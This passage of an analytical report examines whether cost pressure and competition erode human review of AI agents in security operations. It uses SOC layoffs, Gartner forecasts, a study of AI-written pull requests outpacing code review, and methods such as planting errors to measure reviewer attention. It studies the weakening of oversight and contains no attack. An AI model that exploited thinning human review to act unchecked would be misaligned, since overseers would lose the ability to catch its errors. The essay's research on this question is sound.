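Gartner analysts D'Hoinne and Shoard make a more direct connection in *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*. They blame "efficiency programs or budget attrition" for overzealous attempts to automate key parts of incident response, often without rigour. As a result, analysts receive more events that software has already processed, with less explanation of how it reached its results. Reviewers in that position will notice fewer errors even if the approval step stays in place. D'Hoinne and Shoard don't name a company where this happened, so their account is expert opinion and can't show how common the problem is.

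Budgets are tight for both security teams and their vendors. In a survey by the security vendor Barracuda, half of respondents said their employer expected the security team to support expanding digital operations without more resources (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike*). *SentinelOne provides tepid quarterly forecast, to cut 8% jobs* (CNA, 2026) reports that corporate customers are scrutinising deals and taking longer to sign, while larger rivals such as Microsoft bundle security features into their other products. SentinelOne missed its revenue estimate and its shares fell 18% in late trading. A company in that position has strong reason to look for savings, though CNA doesn't connect the job cuts to human review.

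### Layoffs at security companies

Deepwatch, a managed security provider, is the case that best fits the theory. It laid off staff in November 2025 as it launched a set of AI agents called NEXA. Cawley (2025), in *Cybersecurity Firm Deepwatch Fires One Third of Workforce for AI*, cites a TechCrunch report that between 60 and 80 of about 250 employees lost their jobs. That is 24% to 32%, slightly less than the third in the headline. Morris, in *Layoffs Follow Deepwatch’s Push Into AI-Led Security Operations*, attributes the estimate to a current employee and notes that several former staff announced their departure on LinkedIn. John DiLullo, then Deepwatch's chief executive, told TechCrunch that the company was realigning to "accelerate our significant investments in AI and automation".

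According to Morris, many of the lost jobs were in operations and security analysis, the teams that monitor customers and respond to attacks. Three of NEXA's six agents help analysts investigate and contain attacks, and the other three answer customers' questions, such as how exposed they are to threats.

The order of events differs from Hendrycks's story, in which people drop their checks after a long record without mistakes. Deepwatch cut staff as it announced the agents, and DiLullo gave investment, rather than proven accuracy, as the reason. The company may have tested the agents privately beforehand. An employee who spoke to TechCrunch doubted the AI plan, but the view of one unhappy employee after layoffs is weak evidence about the technology.

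Neither Cawley nor Morris reports that Deepwatch removed an approval step, but reviews could have become less thorough without that change. If the cuts fell evenly on the people who review alerts and the number of alerts stayed the same, each remaining analyst would have 32% to 47% more work. A three-minute check would shrink to between two minutes and two minutes 20 seconds unless the agents saved the time elsewhere. In May 2026 Deepwatch (2026) announced a new chief executive and called itself "the leading autonomous SOC platform". The phrase reflects how the company wants customers to see it and doesn't show which decisions still need human approval.

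Other security companies that announced layoffs in May 2026 also mentioned AI:

| Company | Jobs cut | Share of staff | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Wolf | About 250 | Under 10% | Restructuring to fit its long-term strategy |
| SentinelOne | About 230 | About 8% | Investment in growth areas such as AI, data and cloud |
| Cloudflare | About 1,100 | 20% | Reorganising for the "agentic AI era" |

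These layoffs are weaker evidence about human review than the headlines suggest. Hoodline's *Eden Prairie Cyber Star Slashes 250 Jobs in High-Stakes AI Bet* (2026) reports that Arctic Wolf's cuts affected sales, product and marketing teams, so they don't show how many analysts check its alerts. Cloudflare mainly sells protection for websites and networks, and its cuts covered the whole company.

Not all of these companies were struggling, either. TechTarget's *Cloudflare's AI pivot* (2026) reports that Cloudflare had just announced 34% revenue growth and told staff that the layoffs were not a cost-cutting exercise. Morris adds that CrowdStrike, another large security company, laid off 500 people in 2025 while it was generating over $1 billion in free cash flow. These examples don't fit the simple story that rivals force every cut, though a company can feel competitive pressure without losing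 customers, because investors can also demand savings.

Companies may also credit AI for ordinary cost-cutting. IT Channel Oxygen quotes a critic of Cloudflare who argues that a company with more productive workers should hire more of them, and that an "agentic AI era" sounds better in a press release than a falling margin. His suspicion is reasonable, although a company that can't sell more will need fewer workers as each becomes more productive. If companies use AI as an excuse, layoffs are a poor measure of how much work they have handed to agents.

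Surveys of employers have the same weakness. In Barracuda's survey, 56% reported cuts to security staff linked to AI, split evenly between entry-level and higher-level roles. Barracuda asked whether AI had affected headcount "at all", so a team that lost one post counts the same as a team that lost ten. In the SANS survey described earlier, which asked about AI's main effects, far fewer respondents named a smaller headcount.

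### Why review may be hard to restore

An administrator can remove an approval step in minutes by changing a setting. Restoring it requires people who can judge an agent's work, and the company may have stopped training them.

Kulveit and colleagues call the start of this process "anticipatory disinvestment". If employers and workers expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the skills for it. Fewer people can then do the task, which strengthens the case for automating it, even if the AI wasn't good enough when the investment stopped. Dropping first-line analysts from a SOC could turn a claimed shortage into a real one this way.

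There are early signs of this. SANS Institute reports that organisations are hiring experienced people to meet immediate needs and not investing in juniors, and that only 24% give staff well-defined, clearly communicated career paths. The share naming unclear career progression as an obstacle to hiring rose from 9% to 32% in a year. Geller (2026), in *SOC staffers generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain*, reports on a survey by Swimlane, which sells security agents. Swimlane found that AI helped some SOC staff develop new skills but held back the careers of others, and that it would probably eliminate some entry-level jobs.

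Competition can also discourage companies from training beginners. A company that pays to train an analyst can lose them to a rival that spends nothing on training and offers a higher salary. If each company waits for the others to train people, all of them will eventually compete for the same few senior analysts.

D'Hoinne and Shoard predict that by 2028 one third of senior security operations roles will have been vacant for more than a year. They reason that entry-level jobs may drastically decline, so fewer juniors will gain the experience to become incident responders or threat hunters. Their article doesn't explain how Gartner arrived at the one-third figure.

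The forecast shortage is plausible, but 2028 looks early. SANS counts 10 to 15 years of experience as senior, so if employers stopped hiring beginners in 2025, the shortage of seniors wouldn't appear until about 2035. The forecast could come true by 2028 if a "senior" SOC role needs only three to five years of experience, or if many current seniors leave. D'Hoinne and Shoard do mention high turnover among senior staff. Barracuda's finding that employers are also cutting higher-level roles is evidence against the forecast, since dismissed seniors could fill vacancies elsewhere.

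Strike48's *The Roles Required for the AI-Enabled SOC* quotes another Gartner forecast, that by 2028 security operations teams will have 50% more engineers than analysts, or six engineers for every four analysts. Gartner expects the first-line triage role to merge into AI-supported "case validation". People would therefore still check agents' findings, but there would be fewer of them relative to the engineers who build the automation, and new reviewers would start without the years of hands-on triage that trained earlier ones.

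That training helps analysts notice errors. Splunk warns that junior employees without experience and intuition are less likely to spot facts that a language model has invented. Splunk gives no measurements, and Banstola and colleagues studied only experienced analysts, so this evidence doesn't show how large the difference is.

Some reviews would be easier to restore than others. Entry-level vacancies fill quickly, so a SOC could soon hire beginners to recheck closed alerts, if it had senior staff to train them. Approving the isolation of a critical server requires someone who understands the business and has handled real attacks, and no employer can train a person to that level in three months. A company that keeps human approval for containment but lets its senior staff dwindle may have nobody qualified to give it.

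D'Hoinne and Shoard recommend regular manual verification as part of training, along with incentives for senior staff to stay. A junior analyst who investigates five randomly chosen closed alerts from scratch each day would learn the trade and also measure how often the agent is wrong.

### Why approval has survived so far

Most teams that use AI still require human approval for its actions, vendors advertise approval as a feature, and employers often hold a person responsible when an AI-recommended action goes wrong. In Barracuda's survey, 69% of respondents combined AI or automation with human investigation and decisions when responding to incidents.

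Security vendors compete on more than price. Some advertise that they keep people involved, and Prophet Security charges extra for human review. Some buyers evidently value this, so competition can encourage human oversight as well as discourage it.

But vendors can easily promise a human in the loop, and customers can't easily see whether that person is paying attention. A vendor can therefore satisfy a nervous buyer with an approval button and save money by paying for less review time. A manager who fears blame likewise has good reason to keep a named approver, but less reason to give that person enough time. Competition could leave the approval step in place while reviewers spend less and less time on each decision, and none of these surveys would detect it.

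Gartner estimates that only a few per cent of the market uses AI SOC agents, so companies that keep careful review have hardly had time to lose to those that don't. Their survival is therefore weak evidence against the theory that competition wears oversight down.

A company could remove the human analysts from its SOC even if the agents replacing them make mistakes. Human analysts make mistakes too, and the company could decide to accept an agent's errors if they cost less than the staff. D'Hoinne and Shoard argue that complete automation of a SOC is impossible, partly because it would require flawless accuracy, but that accuracy is necessary only for removing people without any harm.

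### Reviews that were never worth their cost

Managers might also drop reviews because the reviews were a waste of money. Under the break-even rule described earlier, when attacks are rare, a $5 check on the most accurate agent design is worth making only if a wrong closure costs more than about $320,000 on average. Below that figure, a team and its competitors would be sensible to stop making the check.

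The same rule implies that review should decline as agents improve. If an agent's error rate halves, each check prevents half as much loss, and some checks are no longer worth doing. A fall in the share of decisions reviewed is therefore consistent with either eroding oversight or good management.

Whether it is reasonable to stop human review depends on what the team knew when it decided. A manager who has measured the agent's error rate and the reviewers' success rate, and has at least estimated the loss from a missed attack, can reasonably decide to stop. A manager who knows only the reviewers' salaries is likely to cut too much, because the savings are certain but the damage is hidden. SANS's AI survey showed that more teams track savings than the share of real threats their AI catches, so many can see the benefit of dropping review but not the harm. Dropping it may still be the right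 decision, but these teams would be deciding without the relevant evidence.

### A software company that doubled its output

Code review has a better record than security operations because software companies log who reviewed each change. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, and a colleague usually reads it before the company merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

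The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a reviewer, which He and colleagues call substantive review, fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

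Those percentages don't show that human work increased. The table below applies them to every 100 original pull requests, assuming the percentages cover the same period as the growth in volume.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | About 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | About 65 |
| Not reviewed by anyone | 11 | About 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes and commented on about two thirds more, but unreviewed changes grew ninefold. Oversight declined mainly because output grew faster than review, not because the company removed reviewers. The same could happen in a SOC if its agents began investigating alerts that nobody used to open.

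The remaining reviews also became lighter. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. This doesn't prove that reviewers stopped reading, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to say about a good change. In fact, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

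He and colleagues found no sudden loss of quality. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code. This favours the view that the lost reviews weren't catching much. But they warn that both measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain, and that a rising number of pull requests can dilute the share of reversals. In security operations, counting reversals would be like counting wrongly isolated servers that were later released, which includes only mistakes somebody noticed and leaves out hidden ones such as wrongly closed alerts.

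The study by He and colleagues covered only one company, which was unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on tool spending. It did not test the effect of competition. The pressure came from a management target that counted merged changes but not how carefully anyone had read them. A SOC that rewards its team for alerts closed per analyst would create the same incentive, even if no rival were undercutting its price.

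*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar decline in open-source AI projects on GitHub. The study covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, and by the end 17% showed traces of AI. These pull requests were less likely to receive a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap vanished when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. Among the group labeled "fleet operators", the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about half in early 2024 to under 30%.

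Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on changes that showed no sign of AI. Either some of those changes involved undetected AI or reviewers were becoming less thorough in general. Open-source projects give their code away, so price competition is unlikely to explain much of the decline. The volume of changes is a better explanation, and high volume could reduce review in a SOC whether or not the company has competitors.

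### What data would settle it

Counting approval steps won't show whether a team has weakened human oversight or sensibly saved reviewers' time, because either can happen with or without a drop in the number of steps. A useful study would need to measure error rates and reviewers' attention before and after a team cuts its reviews.

| What to measure | If the team is economising sensibly | If competition is eroding review |
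|---|---|---|
| The agent's error rate before the cut | Known and low | Unknown, or no lower than before |
| Which reviews go first | Those that prevent the least loss | Those that cost the most |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers notice | Stable on the reviews that remain | Falling while approvals continue |
| Response to a serious missed attack | The team restores some reviews | Reviews stay away because of cost or lack of staff |
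| Effect of a rival's price cut | Little change in review | Less review, with the same agent and alerts |

Reviewers' attention is the cheapest to measure. A team could plant known errors among the agent's verdicts, as Bono did in his phishing trial. If reviewers noticed half of the errors before a cut and a quarter afterwards, the team would need about 55 planted errors in each period to detect the drop four times out of five. Reviewing all 110 at three minutes each would cost about $550 in reviewers' time. Writing convincing errors would take longer, and the team would have to keep them from triggering real actions.

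A managed provider could adapt the method He and colleagues used to study developers' output. They compared each developer before and after adopting AI with coworkers whose use hadn't changed in the same months. A provider that switches on automatic closure for different customers at different times could audit a random sample of every customer's closed alerts each month. If missed attacks rose for customers after the switch but not for those still waiting, the human reviews had been catching attacks. Attacks are rare, so the provider would need many customers or a long period, and customers who volunteer first may have the simplest networks.

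To test the effect of competition, researchers could compare managed providers with in-house SOCs that use the same agent on similar alerts. An in-house SOC suffers the full damage from the attacks it misses. If providers spent less time on each review and missed more planted errors than in-house teams, the likely reasons would be price competition and customers' inability to see how well the reviews were done. If both groups spent about as long on each review and missed about as many errors, competition would probably not be the cause of any decline they shared.
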